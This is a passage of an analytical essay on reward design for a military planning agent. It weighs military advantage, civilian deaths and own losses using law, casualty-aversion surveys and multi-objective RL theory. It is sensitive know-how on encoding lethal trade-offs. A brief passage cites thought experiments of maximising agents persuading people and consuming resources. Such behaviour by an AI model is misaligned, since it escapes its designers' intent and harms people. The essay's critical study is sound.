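Including own losses can also distort the check in the other direction. If the command post is worth 3 points, the raid scores 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 with own losses included, so it would fail a test that requires a positive score. But an attack does not become excessive towards civilians because the attacker loses two soldiers. Without the term for own losses, the raid scores 2 and the missile strike scores 0.

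The role of soldiers' safety is more settled in the duty to take precautions. The Quebec experts had no doubt that it affects which precautions are feasible. The staff therefore asks whether it can reasonably carry out the raid even though it expects two soldiers to die. If so, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the raid. If not, the staff has to weigh the missile strike's 6 civilian deaths against the value of the command post alone. If those deaths would be excessive, it must either accept the risk of the raid or leave the post standing.

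The law does not specify how many soldiers an army must risk before a raid stops being feasible. A committee that reviewed the Kosovo bombing for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia listed this as an unresolved question, along with how to weigh military advantage against civilian harm.

### Troops already under fire

There is less legal disagreement when soldiers are already in danger. The Quebec experts generally agreed that destroying a tank about to fire on one's own soldiers offers more advantage than destroying it when it is not. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) reports that commanders almost always rate such strikes as highly valuable, because the strikes protect soldiers and prevent the mission from failing. Its example is Israel's June 2024 hostage rescue at Nuseirat in Gaza. Rescuers came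 under fierce fire as they left with the hostages, and Israeli forces replied with overwhelming force. The reported civilian harm was large, and the article does not judge whether the attacks were lawful.

These situations matter for the size of wC as well as wL. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) note in *Inconstant Care* that planned air operations rarely cause large numbers of civilian deaths, while unplanned strikes to help troops under fire, and ground fighting in populated areas, are much more likely to do so. An agent that plans only scheduled strikes would seldom have to choose between protecting its own troops and sparing civilians.

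Several of the Quebec experts said that soldiers under fire think of self-defence and do not assess proportionality themselves. A soldier who reasons this way may put his own survival above every other concern, which amounts to an unlimited wL for that moment. Some armed forces have therefore moved towards a rule modelled on police powers, under which soldiers protect civilians as well as themselves and may have to avoid all incidental civilian harm. Other experts thought self-defence was irrelevant, because in war soldiers may attack enemy fighters whether or not they are under threat.

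### What the public would accept

A designer who finds no rate in ethics or law might look for one in public opinion. Since the Vietnam War, American politicians have worried that voters will support only wars in which few Americans die. Reluctance among the public, politicians or commanders to accept losses on their own side is called casualty aversion. Researchers have tried to measure it with polls and with experiments in which people choose between the lives of soldiers and those of foreign civilians.

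In August 2014, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran an experiment on a choice much like the one between missile and raid. As they explain in OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force*, a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story about a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. An artillery strike would kill 200 Afghan civilians and put no American soldiers at risk. A house-to-house assault would kill no civilians but between 5 and 50 Americans, depending on the version of the story. When the assault would kill 5 Americans, 50.5% preferred it. When it would kill 50, nearly three quarters preferred the artillery strike.

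The journal article *Not Just a War Theory* concludes in its abstract that most Americans will risk soldiers' lives to avert a larger number of civilian deaths. In the version with 5 soldiers, this held by only half a percentage point, and at a rate of 40 civilians per soldier. At 4 civilians per soldier, only about a quarter of respondents would have sent the soldiers in. In the command post example the rate is 2, so even fewer might choose the raid, though people may think differently about small numbers.

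Sagan and Valentino's better-known experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), describes an imagined war with Iran in which the United States could continue a ground offensive that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city. According to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, respondents preferred the bombing if it would kill 100,000 civilians, whether the bombs were nuclear or conventional, but preferred the offensive if the bombing would kill 2 million. Even so, Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent the invasion.

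The figures for preference and approval differ because a respondent can prefer the offensive and still support a president who chooses the bomb. The median respondent's own rate lies somewhere between 5 and 100 civilians per soldier, while approval stays above half even at 100. A designer who took wL from the approval figure would be treating the most that people will tolerate from their leaders as what they want.

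Dill and Schubiger tested more factors at once. In August 2017 they asked 3,000 American adults to compare strategies for a war against an invented country called Esor. Each respondent saw five pairs of strategies, with American losses, enemy losses, civilian casualties, cost and the chance of success chosen at random so that the researchers could estimate the average effect of each. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy forecast to cause 3 million civilian casualties than one forecast to cause 3,000. Raising the forecast of American casualties from 200 to 20,000 had about the same effect.

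| Choice | Civilian toll | American toll | Civilians per American | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan village | 200 | 50 | 4 | nearly three quarters prefer the artillery |
| Iran | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 | most prefer the bombing |
| Afghan village | 200 | 5 | 40 | about half prefer the artillery |
| Iran | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 | most prefer the offensive, but 60% would approve the bombing |
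| Esor | 3,000,000 | 20,000 | about 150 | similar loss of support for each toll |

The last rate is the least reliable, because the Esor tolls count casualties, which include the wounded, and because support does not fall in proportion to losses. An increase from 200 to 20,000 American casualties lowered support for a strategy by about 20 points, and a further increase to 200,000 lowered it by only about 12 more. Each casualty in the second increase had about a fifteenth of the effect of one in the first. Some of this difference may come from the format, since support can shift only a limited amount in a choice between two strategies. Either way, a constant wL could not match the pattern.

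The same study also gives some support for putting a weight on civilian deaths. When respondents compared single attacks that put no Americans at risk, a forecast of 2,000 civilian deaths rather than almost none reduced support by about 31 points, and a crucial rather than insignificant contribution to victory raised it by about 20. The effect of civilian deaths did not clearly depend on how much the attack contributed to victory. Dill and Schubiger take this as a sign that respondents do not apply the proportionality rule, but a weighted sum would also produce this pattern, because its terms add independently.

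### Why the rate moves

The surveys suggest that the public's rate depends on the war, the people in danger and what respondents know. A designer who used one fixed rate would therefore struggle to defend it as the voters' own.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that the American public tolerates losses mainly when it expects to win, and to a lesser extent when it believes the war is right. They reanalysed published polls about the Iraq war and ran their own in 2003 and 2004. If they are right, wL should fall as victory becomes more likely. But Dill and Schubiger found that although a higher chance of success made a strategy more popular, American casualties reduced support by about as much whether victory was likely or not.

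Respondents to the Iraq polls may have said that victory was likely because they already supported the war, which would make optimism look like a cause of tolerance for casualties. Dill and Schubiger avoided that problem by assigning the chance of success at random, but their war was fictional, so respondents had no real casualties to mourn. Their result is a better test of how people trade one stated number against another, while the Iraq polls are closer to how voters react to a war that goes on for years.

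The rate also varies by nationality. Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, and found Israelis significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to prioritize protecting friendly soldiers over foreign civilians. They linked this to stronger nationalism and to a belief that Israeli soldiers do not consent to risk their lives. They also tested respondents' self-interest, but it did not explain the differences between individuals. If consent matters in this way, citizens' preferred wL might rise if their country introduced conscription, even though the soldiers and civilians would be no different as human beings.

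Political views have a similar effect. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* reports six studies in Israel and the United States in which conservatives were consistently more willing than liberals to accept incidental killings of civilians. In the 2014 experiments, Americans also accepted more Afghan deaths when the villagers supported the Taliban, although the law gives no weight to a civilian's political sympathies. Officers' rate may also differ from the public's. In a study by the Israel Democracy Institute, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

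The surveys partly measure motives unrelated to the trade between lives. In another version of the Iran experiment, according to War on the Rocks, more than 40% of respondents would kill 100,000 Iranians rather than let Ayatollah Khamenei remain as a spiritual leader. Sagan and Valentino concluded that respondents were not simply comparing American with Iranian lives. A designer who calculated wL from the answers to the main experiment would include such motives in the weight, and the agent would then apply it to villages where they are irrelevant.

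People can only react to deaths they hear about. Johns and Davies (2019) found that civilian casualties lowered support for military action. The effects were moderate but held across different scenarios, and the number of dead mattered more than strongly humanising descriptions of them. Their respondents read the number before they answered, but in a real war newspapers name dead soldiers within days, while a dead villager may never be counted. A wL calculated from real support for a war would therefore partly measure news coverage and give almost no weight to unreported losses.

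### Rates implied by what armies do

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, mostly from high altitude, and lost nobody in combat. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. To work out how NATO weighed its airmen's lives against civilian lives, we would need to know how many civilians flying lower would have saved and how many airmen it would have killed, and nobody has those figures. Suppose flying lower would have saved 100 of the civilians and killed 5 airmen. NATO's choice would then imply a rate of at least 20 civilians per airman. If crews under fire would have aimed no better from a lower altitude, flying high protected airmen without killing more civilians, and the choice implies no rate.

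In Afghanistan, by contrast, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, issued a tactical directive in July 2009 that restricted air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Commanders called the wider approach "courageous restraint". One Quebec expert recalled that it required troops to accept casualties of their own to reduce civilian ones, for the sake of the whole campaign, and that other commanders criticised it.

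Christopher Kolenda, who worked on the reforms, reports in War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* that they had reduced civilian deaths caused by the international force by 69% by 2012. He says they also advanced the mission and protected the force, and argues that if protecting civilians had required sacrificing American lives, the number of troops killed should have risen and stayed high. If he is right, the old practice killed civilians unnecessarily, and the force could reduce those deaths without losing more soldiers. The reforms therefore don't show how many soldiers' lives the force would give up to save a civilian's.

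Kolenda's argument is reasonable but not conclusive. American troop numbers rose sharply in 2010 and then fell, and where they fought also changed. The force's total losses could stay flat even if the directive caused some units to lose men in particular firefights. Comparing similar units in similar fights, under stricter and looser rules, would answer the question better than yearly totals. Kolenda also helped design the policy he defends.

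Procurement looks like a cleaner source for the weights, because a ministry that buys armour pays a known price for the number of lives it expects to save. Suppose it pays an extra $400,000 per vehicle for 1,000 better-armoured vehicles and expects them to save 40 soldiers. That is $10 million per soldier. The designer also needs a price for civilians. If the same ministry spent $50 million on smaller bombs that it expected to spare 50 civilians, that price would be $1 million per civilian, and the weight on own losses (wL) would be ten times the weight on civilian harm (wC).

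The second price would be poor evidence, though. A ministry can only pay for lives it expects to save, and the Pentagon's critics say nobody has properly compared its forecasts of civilian harm with the results. Low spending on civilian protection could mean that officials didn't know what it would achieve. The two purchases may also come from different budgets, and officials may never have compared them.

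### Should a revealed rate become a weight?

The best argument for using a revealed rate is democratic. Voters pay for the war and supply its soldiers, and an engineer has no better claim than they do to decide how many civilian lives a soldier's life is worth. Casualty aversion is also a practical constraint, because a government that loses public support may have to withdraw before the mission succeeds.

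Neither point justifies copying the rate. The foreign civilians whose lives are being weighed don't vote. A deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful whatever the public thinks, so majority approval for bombing an Iranian city cannot set a weight for lawful planning. Gillard's reading of the law would exclude political support from military advantage, but raising wL to protect a government's popularity would count it anyway, as part of own losses.

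Even where the public is the right judge, the designer would have to choose which public opinion to use. The same respondents gave different answers when asked what they preferred and what they approved of. A rate measured in Israel would differ from one measured in Britain, and one measured before a war might no longer hold by its second year. If the reward fixed one of these rates, the agent would keep acting on it after the opinion that justified it had changed.

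It is also unclear whose losses L should include. The ICRC report defines force protection as covering allied forces as well as the force's own. The public may react strongly to a national soldier's death and hardly at all to an ally's. In the al-Jadidah strike, the troops near the building were Iraqi and the aircraft was American. If the weight ignored allied deaths, the reward would include almost no penalty for losses in raids by local partners, and the agent would learn to prefer those raids.

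### Counting the same loss twice

A soldier's death is a loss in itself, and it also leaves the force with one fewer soldier for the next fight. If the simulation continues after the raid, the results of later battles already reflect the second effect, because a smaller force wins less. If the designer has also included that effect in wL, the reward penalizes the agent for it twice.

Suppose a staff values a soldier's life at 1 point and the capacity lost with each death at 0.3 points, so it sets wL at 1.3. With wC = 0.7 and M = 10, the missile strike scores 5.8 and the raid scores 10 − 1.4 − 2.6 = 6.0, so the raid is better. If the simulation also carries the two losses into later battles, it counts the lost capacity twice, and the raid's score falls by another 0.6 points to 5.4. The agent then chooses the missile strike, which kills four more civilians than the raid that the staff's own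 values favor.

To avoid this, the designer has to match wL to the length of the run. If the run ends when the raid does, wL should include the value of lost capacity. If the run covers a campaign, wL should contain only the value of the life itself. A run that stops halfway through the campaign needs a value in between, and a discount factor complicates the choice further because it reduces the weight of later battles.

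Corbett's squad agent can be penalized for the same losses in several ways. It loses points for each soldier killed and more if the whole squad dies, and each death makes it less likely to earn the points for victory. A squad of ten that is wiped out loses 10 points directly, twice the sum of the ten separate penalties. These overlapping penalties may help the agent learn, but they mean that its real trade-off differs from the rate of about 1.1 enemy soldiers for one friendly soldier.

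The same mistake can occur with strikes that support troops under fire. Suppose destroying a tank is worth 3 points, and the tank is about to kill two soldiers whose lives count 2 points each. A staff that follows the Quebec experts adds the soldiers' lives to the advantage, raising it to 7. If the simulator also subtracts own losses, a plan that leaves the tank alone scores −4. The gap between attacking and waiting is then 11 points instead of 7, so at wC = 0.5 the agent would accept up to 22 expected civilian deaths instead of 14.

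Civilian deaths can also lead to more attacks on a force's own soldiers. Dill, Sagan and Valentino cite research that local populations often respond to such deaths by giving insurgents more support. If a simulation included this effect, an agent with a low wC would be more careful to avoid civilian deaths, because they would put its own side at risk. The designer would then have to leave the effect out of wC, or the agent would count part of each civilian death twice and avoid some attacks that its commanders would have chosen.

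## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum express?

Even if a government has settled on the weights wC and wL and its staff agree on how to score military advantage, the agent may never choose the plan its commanders want, because a weighted sum can express only some preferences.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that knowledge, perception and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise in an agent that maximises one reward. They write that one reward can capture a weighted mix of objectives, a balance between early and late gains, and a preference for or against risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes that passage. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several separate objectives as a special case, and expect a method that solves the general problem to solve the special cases too. If they are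 right, a designer loses nothing by combining advantage, civilian harm and own losses before training starts.

### When preferences add up

Decision analysts have a test for whether a person's preferences over several attributes can be represented by a sum with one term for each attribute. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard textbook on such choices in the 1970s, call the condition additive independence. It holds if a person comparing two gambles cares only about the chances of each level of advantage and each number of deaths, not about which levels and numbers occur together.

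We could test a commander with two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

- Gamble 1 brings either an advantage of 10 with 12 civilian deaths, or no advantage and no deaths.
- Gamble 2 brings either an advantage of 10 with no deaths, or no advantage and 12 deaths.

Both gambles give an even chance of 10 points and an even chance of 12 deaths, so additive independence requires the commander to be indifferent between them. A weighted sum always gives them equal expected scores, which are both 2 when wC = 0.5. A commander who thinks deaths are worse when they achieve nothing would prefer gamble 1, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

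There are reasonable arguments for and against indifference between the two gambles. The 12 people and their families lose as much in one as in the other, and the survey answers that Dill and Schubiger collected, which fitted a weighted sum, also lean towards indifference. But a commander has to justify what happened, and 12 deaths are harder to justify if they brought no military advantage. The proportionality rule does not obviously settle the matter, because it applies to the forecast before an attack, and both gambles have the same average forecast of 5 points and 6 deaths.

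Additive independence is also not enough to produce weights. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Peter Fishburn proved that additive independence makes total utility a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute. A weighted sum also requires each function to be a straight line. For deaths, this means that a one-in-ten chance of 120 is as bad as a certain 12. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent a government that fears one catastrophe more than a series of smaller tolls, even if its utility is additive.

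Keeney derived more general formulas in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, with the additive one as a special case. The simplest extension adds a term in which the attributes multiply each other:

R = M − wC·C + k·M·C

With wC = 0.5 and k = 0.02, a death weighs 0.5 in an attack that gains nothing and 0.3 in an attack that gains 10 points. Gamble 1 now averages 3.2 and gamble 2 still averages 2, so the ranking matches that of the commander who prefers gamble 1. A designer can include this term when rewarding a single attack, because the simulator has recorded both M and C when the attack ends. The reward is still one number, but it is no longer a weighted sum of M and C.

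### A plan that no weight selects

Suppose plan A has a military advantage of 10 and 12 expected civilian deaths, and plan Z has an advantage of 2 and no expected civilian deaths. The staff then adds plan B, with an advantage of 5 and 7 expected civilian deaths. Own losses are the same for all three plans.

None of these plans is better than another on both counts, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of options where no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A fourth plan with an advantage of 4 and 8 expected deaths would not be on the front, because plan B has a greater advantage and fewer expected deaths. Any sensible rule can discard that fourth plan without knowing the exchange rate, which matters only for choosing among the plans on the front.

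Plan B beats plan A when 5 − 7·wC > 10 − 12·wC, which means wC > 1. It beats plan Z when 5 − 7·wC > 2, which means wC < 3/7, or about 0.43. No weight meets both conditions, so the weighted sum can't rank plan B first.

| wC | Plan A | Plan B | Plan Z | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2 | A |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | A and Z |
| 1.00 | −2 | −2 | 2 | Z |
| 1.20 | −4.4 | −3.4 | 2 | Z |

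A commander could still want plan B for an ordinary reason. The attack might have to delay an enemy column for a day, which takes an advantage of at least 4, and the commander might otherwise want as few civilian deaths as possible. Plan Z fails the requirement, and plan B kills five fewer people than plan A. No value of wC reproduces the simple rule "at least 4 points of advantage, then the fewest deaths".

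On a graph with deaths along the bottom and advantage up the side, the straight line from plan Z to plan A reaches an advantage of about 6.67 at 7 deaths. Plan B, which also has 7 deaths, has an advantage of 5, so it lies below the line. A weighted sum can select only plans on the outer edge of the front, called the convex hull, so it cannot select plan B.

Dents appear when most of the gain comes from the last strikes. In the earlier example of two air-defence sites, one was worth 2 points and the pair 10, at 4 expected deaths per strike. No weight selects the single strike, because it beats doing nothing only if wC is below 0.5 and beats the double strike only if wC is above 2. Now suppose three unrelated targets are worth 6, 3 and 1 points, with 2 expected deaths each. The agent attacks the first if wC is below 3, the second if it is below 1.5 and the third if it is below 0.5, so a suitable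 weight can produce any number of strikes from zero to three. A weighted sum is therefore more likely to miss a sensible option when the target is a bridge that has to fall completely than when it is a string of separate supply trucks.

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the staff scored the advantage wrongly. If 4 points are enough to delay the column, plan A is not worth twice as much as plan B. If the staff rescores A, B and Z as 10, 9 and 0, plan B has the highest weighted sum at any wC between 0.2 and about 1.29. Rescoring works well for a staff that ranks finished plans, since it can score each plan's total effect. It is harder to apply in training, where the agent collects advantage in pieces. If two attacks in the same run gain 2 points each, the second brings the total to the required 4 and should get a much larger reward than the first. A reward that depends only on the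 current attack gives both the same amount.

### Averages and single attacks

Another reply is that nobody needs plan B. If the staff tosses a coin for each operation and carries out plan A on heads and plan Z on tails, the average result is 6 points of advantage and 6 deaths per operation. Plan B is worse on both, with 5 points and 7 deaths.

According to Hayes and colleagues, weighted sums are enough if the agent may choose among policies at random, because some mixture of the policies that weighted sums select will do at least as well on average, on every objective, as any given alternative. If the agent may not randomize, a designer who wants access to every trade-off also has to find the plans that no weighted sum selects.

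One legal objection to the coin is that the proportionality rule applies to each attack, so on heads the staff still has to show that 12 deaths are not excessive for an advantage of 10. If they are excessive, the tails days do not make up for it. If plan A is lawful by itself, this objection disappears, and the case for the coin is strong because it would save about a hundred lives. The commander who needs to delay a column would object that the column gets through on tails. Hayes and colleagues compare this to a doctor picking medicine at random, which patients would probably object to, and to a dam policy that sometimes drained the whole reservoir, which no town would accept however good its average.

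Researchers distinguish two ways of applying a preference to uncertain results. Scalarised expected returns means averaging a policy's results over many runs and then judging how good the average is. Expected scalarised returns means judging how good each run's result is and then averaging those judgments. Hayes and colleagues explain the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones and only the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day.

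With a weighted sum, the two methods always agree. With the commander's rule they do not. Suppose an operation scores minus its number of deaths if it gains at least 4 points, and −100 if it doesn't:

| Option | Average result (M, C) | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 5, 7 | −7 | −7 |
| Coin toss between A and Z | 6, 6 | −6 | −56 |

The coin toss looks slightly better when we score its average, but far worse when we score each operation. The score of −100 for a failed operation is arbitrary, but any score below −2 would put plan B ahead in the last column.

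The legal test fits neither method exactly. It judges each attack by its forecast, which is close to an average over the ways the attack might go, but it does not allow a good attack to offset a bad one. A designer who wanted to follow the test would apply the scoring rule to each attack's forecast and then add up the results.

### What Skalse and Abate proved

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate turn the plan B problem into a general theorem. They consider an agent with several objectives and a rule for ranking its policies by their average totals on each. They ask when a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current situation and the action taken there, can give the same ranking. They prove that if any such reward can, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. If no weighted sum can express an aim, then no other Markovian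 reward can express it either.

The proof starts by counting how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. Suppose a policy strikes a bunker at the first step and a radar at the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its counts are 1 for the bunker and 0.9 for the radar. If the reward is 10 for the bunker and 4 for the radar, the total is 10·1 + 4·0.9 = 13.6. For any reward, the total is found by multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results, so it is linear in the counts.

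The totals for advantage and deaths are also linear in the counts. By assumption, the ranking depends only on these totals, so two policies with the same totals must get the same combined reward. Skalse and Abate show that the possible counts vary in enough directions to extend this fact from actual policies to the whole space around them. In that space, the combined reward is linear and depends only on the linear totals, so it must be a weighted sum of them.

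Applied to averages, plan B's rule of "at least 4 points, then the fewest deaths" ranks the coin toss first with 6 deaths, then plan B with 7, then plan A with 12, and plan Z last. No single reward can produce this ranking, because any single reward scores the coin toss exactly halfway between plans A and Z and so cannot rank it above both.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four kinds of aim and show that no Markovian reward can express any of them, except in trivial cases. One is the commander's rule, which is trivial if, for instance, every available policy reaches the threshold, because the agent can then simply minimise deaths. The other three are to maximise one objective and use the next only to break ties, to make the worst objective as good as possible, and to meet as many thresholds as possible.

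They compare their theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi supposed that a group ranks gambles by expected utility and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member expects the same utility from both. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If we replace the members with military gain, civilian harm and own losses, his result implies that a planner must use a weighted sum if they rank gambles by expected utility and care only about the average of each quantity. The commander who preferred gamble 1 rejects the assumption that only averages matter, because both gambles have the same averages.

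### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about ranking all policies. If the designer only wants one particular policy to score highest, Skalse and Abate note that a suitable reward always exists, provided that the policy does not choose at random or depend on the past. The designer could give 1 point whenever the agent follows plan B and nothing otherwise. But to write that reward, the designer must already know plan B, which removes most of the reason for training an agent. Skalse and Abate add that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Corbett's squad agent, for example, mostly settled on a poor policy.

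The designer can also add the rewards received so far to the agent's description of its situation, as in methods that Hayes and colleagues describe. If that description includes the advantage gained and the civilians killed since the run began, the simulator can give the whole reward at the end, as minus the number of deaths if the advantage reached 4 and −100 if it did not. Plan B then scores −7, plan A −12 and plan Z −100, so the agent prefers plan B. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers rankings by average totals, because this reward is calculated separately for each run. It makes training harder, though, because the agent learns nothing from its reward until the run is over, and then has to work out which of its many decisions led to the result.

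Silver and colleagues' claim about risk has a similar limit. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the total under one equals the total under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no adjustment to the reward that preserves this order can make the agent more cautious about the same totals. For example, if the original reward leads an agent to prefer an even chance of 11 points or nothing, which averages 5.5, to a certain 5, no such adjustment can reverse that preference.

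A designer who fears mass-casualty events could penalise each attack by the square of the civilian deaths it causes. The penalty would be 144 for 12 deaths and 14,400 for 120, so a one-in-ten chance of 120 deaths would count ten times as much as a certain 12. The same method fails for total deaths over a run, because two attacks with 12 deaths each add up to a penalty of 288, while the square of 24 is 576. To reach 576, the reward would have to penalise the second attack three times as much as the first, so it would have to depend on the past. Skalse and Abate accept that an exception is possible where the designer knows exactly which runs can occur, but the resulting reward would no longer work in a different environment.

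Their last result concerns instructions about what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as always being able to return to its starting point. The duty in Article 57 to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful suggests a military version, which is to keep the ability to call the attack off for as long as possible. In any one simulator, a designer can list the situations from which the agent can still cancel and reward it for staying in them. But no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment. If the real missile responds to an abort signal more slowly than the simulated one, the list will include situations from which the agent can no longer cancel.

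### The reply to "Reward is enough"

Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but they argue that this covers too few trade-offs. No weighting favours a plan in a concave region of the Pareto front, and a single number cannot represent a strict order of priorities. They also argue that lists of rewards are the more general form, because a method built for lists can handle a single reward, but not the reverse.

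A weighted sum cannot follow a strict priority exactly, though this matters less in practice than it may seem. Suppose a designer wants avoiding civilian deaths to take priority over any military gain. Even with wC = 1,000, an advantage of 10 outweighs a one-in-200 chance of killing one civilian. But an agent that followed the priority exactly would avoid almost every attack, because doing nothing usually carries a lower risk to civilians, and few commanders or lawyers want that. Plan B is the stronger example, because a commander might actually give the rule that selects it.

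Vamplew and colleagues consider another defence of the single reward, that an agent might develop separate internal objectives to maximise it. Evolution, for example, favours only reproduction but produced animals that respond separately to hunger, thirst and pain. They answer that such an agent would have to change its own structure, and that designers can more easily supply several objectives from the start. They also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources.

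The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask where intelligence comes from, and an agent could become very capable by maximising a reward that expresses its commanders' wishes badly. The important question for a military planner is whether the reward expresses those wishes well, and on that question the mathematics supports Vamplew and colleagues. But their paper is not independent of the guide by Hayes and colleagues, because nine of the paper's twelve authors also worked on the guide. Skalse and Abate reached a similar conclusion by a separate proof.

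### Thresholds, priorities and curved scores

Instead of a weighted sum, a designer can use a rule with thresholds. To follow the commander's order, the agent first drops every plan with an advantage below 4, which leaves A and B. It then keeps the plan with the fewest expected civilian deaths. If two plans tie, it picks the one with lower own losses. Rules of engagement can also serve as hard constraints that remove a plan before the agent compares the rest.

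A variant ranks the objectives by priority and allows some slack. Suppose advantage comes first, with a slack of 5 points. The best plan offers 10, so the agent keeps every plan that offers at least 5, which again leaves A and B. It then picks B because B causes fewer deaths. With no slack it would pick A. If deaths came first with no slack, it would pick Z.

These rules also imply exchange rates between advantage and civilian deaths, and the rates are extreme. Below the threshold, no reduction in deaths makes up for missing advantage, so a plan with 3.9 points and no deaths loses to one with 4 points and 50 deaths. Above it, no amount of extra advantage justifies a single further death. The choice can also change abruptly with the scoring. If a second analyst gives plan B 3.9 points instead of 5, the rule selects plan A and the expected toll rises from 7 to 12. A plan that meets the threshold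 must still pass the legal test, because plan B's 7 deaths could be excessive for its advantage.

Agents can also have trouble learning to meet thresholds. Suppose an agent must gain at least 4 points on average over good and bad weather. Whether it can accept a weak attack in bad weather depends on how much it gains in good weather, which it can't tell from the bad-weather situation alone. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty for agents that make local decisions but have aims that depend on averages. Skalse and Abate cite methods for handling strict priorities and thresholds, and propose one that could handle any smooth function of the average totals.

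Instead of a sharp threshold, the designer can use a score that measures how far each plan falls short of an ideal. The best-known version, named after the mathematician Chebyshev, works as follows:

1. Take the best value of each objective over all the plans. Here that is an advantage of 10 and no deaths.
2. For each plan, calculate the shortfall on each objective and multiply it by a weight.
3. Keep only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls.
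4. Choose the plan for which this figure is smallest.

With equal weights of 1, plan A falls short by 12 deaths, plan B by 5 points and 7 deaths, and plan Z by 8 points. The largest shortfalls are 12, 7 and 8 respectively, so plan B wins. With the weight on advantage fixed at 1, plan B wins for any weight on deaths between about 0.42 and 1.14.

This score has a serious flaw for legal purposes, because a staff officer could change which attack goes ahead by adding a plan that nobody would approve. Suppose the added plan has an advantage of 20 and 100 expected deaths. It raises the ideal advantage to 20, the figures for A, B and Z become 12, 15 and 18, and the choice moves from plan B to plan A. A weighted sum does not have this flaw, because each plan's score depends only on that plan.

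In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2020) tried to avoid weights on the rewards, because weights are hard to choose when objectives have different units. Their algorithm learns separately how good each action is for each objective. For each objective, it then works out how the policy should change to do better, within a limit the designer sets on the size of the change. It then trains one policy to fit all the proposed changes together. An objective with a higher limit has more influence on that policy. Multiplying every military advantage score by 10 makes no difference, which removes one of the difficulties caused by military advantage having no unit.

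With this method, somebody still has to give plan A its 10. A lawyer who knows how far an objective may change the policy during training also cannot tell from that limit how many civilian deaths the agent will accept for a given gain. Somebody would have to estimate this exchange rate from the finished agent's behaviour, whereas it is explicit in a weighted sum.

### Choosing after the options are known

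All these methods require the designer to settle the trade-off before training. The alternative is to train a set of policies that cover the Pareto front, show their expected results to the people responsible, and let them choose. A commander who sees the figures for plans A, B and Z can pick B without specifying a weight or a rule.

Hayes and colleagues recommend this approach when preferences are unknown, hard to put into words or likely to change. One of their examples is military procurement, where a new government may weigh cost against the protection of personnel differently from the last one. If a set of policies is ready, the government can switch without training a new policy. People may also notice something missing once they see the results. In another example, the designers of a city's traffic system treat pollution as one objective until a map shows high levels around a school,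 and then split it in two. Officers looking at a set of plans might similarly find that most of the expected harm falls near one hospital.

Researchers produce such sets in two ways. The simpler one trains an ordinary agent many times with different weights and keeps the distinct policies that result. Because each run uses a weighted sum, this method misses every plan in a dent. The other changes the learning algorithm. In Pareto Q-learning, for example, the agent stores a set of possible results for each action in each situation, such as "10 points and 12 deaths" and "5 points and 7 deaths", and deletes only those that another result beats on every objective. Plan B survives because neither A nor Z beats it on both objectives.

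Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the weighted sum with the Chebyshev score in small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent steers a submarine in search of treasure. The more valuable treasures lie further away, and the agent loses a point for each step. They used a version where the whole front curves inwards, so that eight of the ten best trade-offs resemble plan B. They trained agents with 11 weight settings for each method and repeated everything ten times.

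| Method | Best trade-offs kept, out of 10 | Share of the front covered by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 97.0% |
| Chebyshev score | 3 | 97.2% |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 99.997% |

The weighted sum kept only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as expected from the mathematics. The Chebyshev score can in principle reach plans in a dent, and the agents using it did find more of them during training, but they lost most of them before the end. The last column shows a standard measure of quality, the volume of results that a set of policies matches or beats, which I have divided by its largest possible value. It hardly distinguishes the methods, although one offers a commander two options and another nine.

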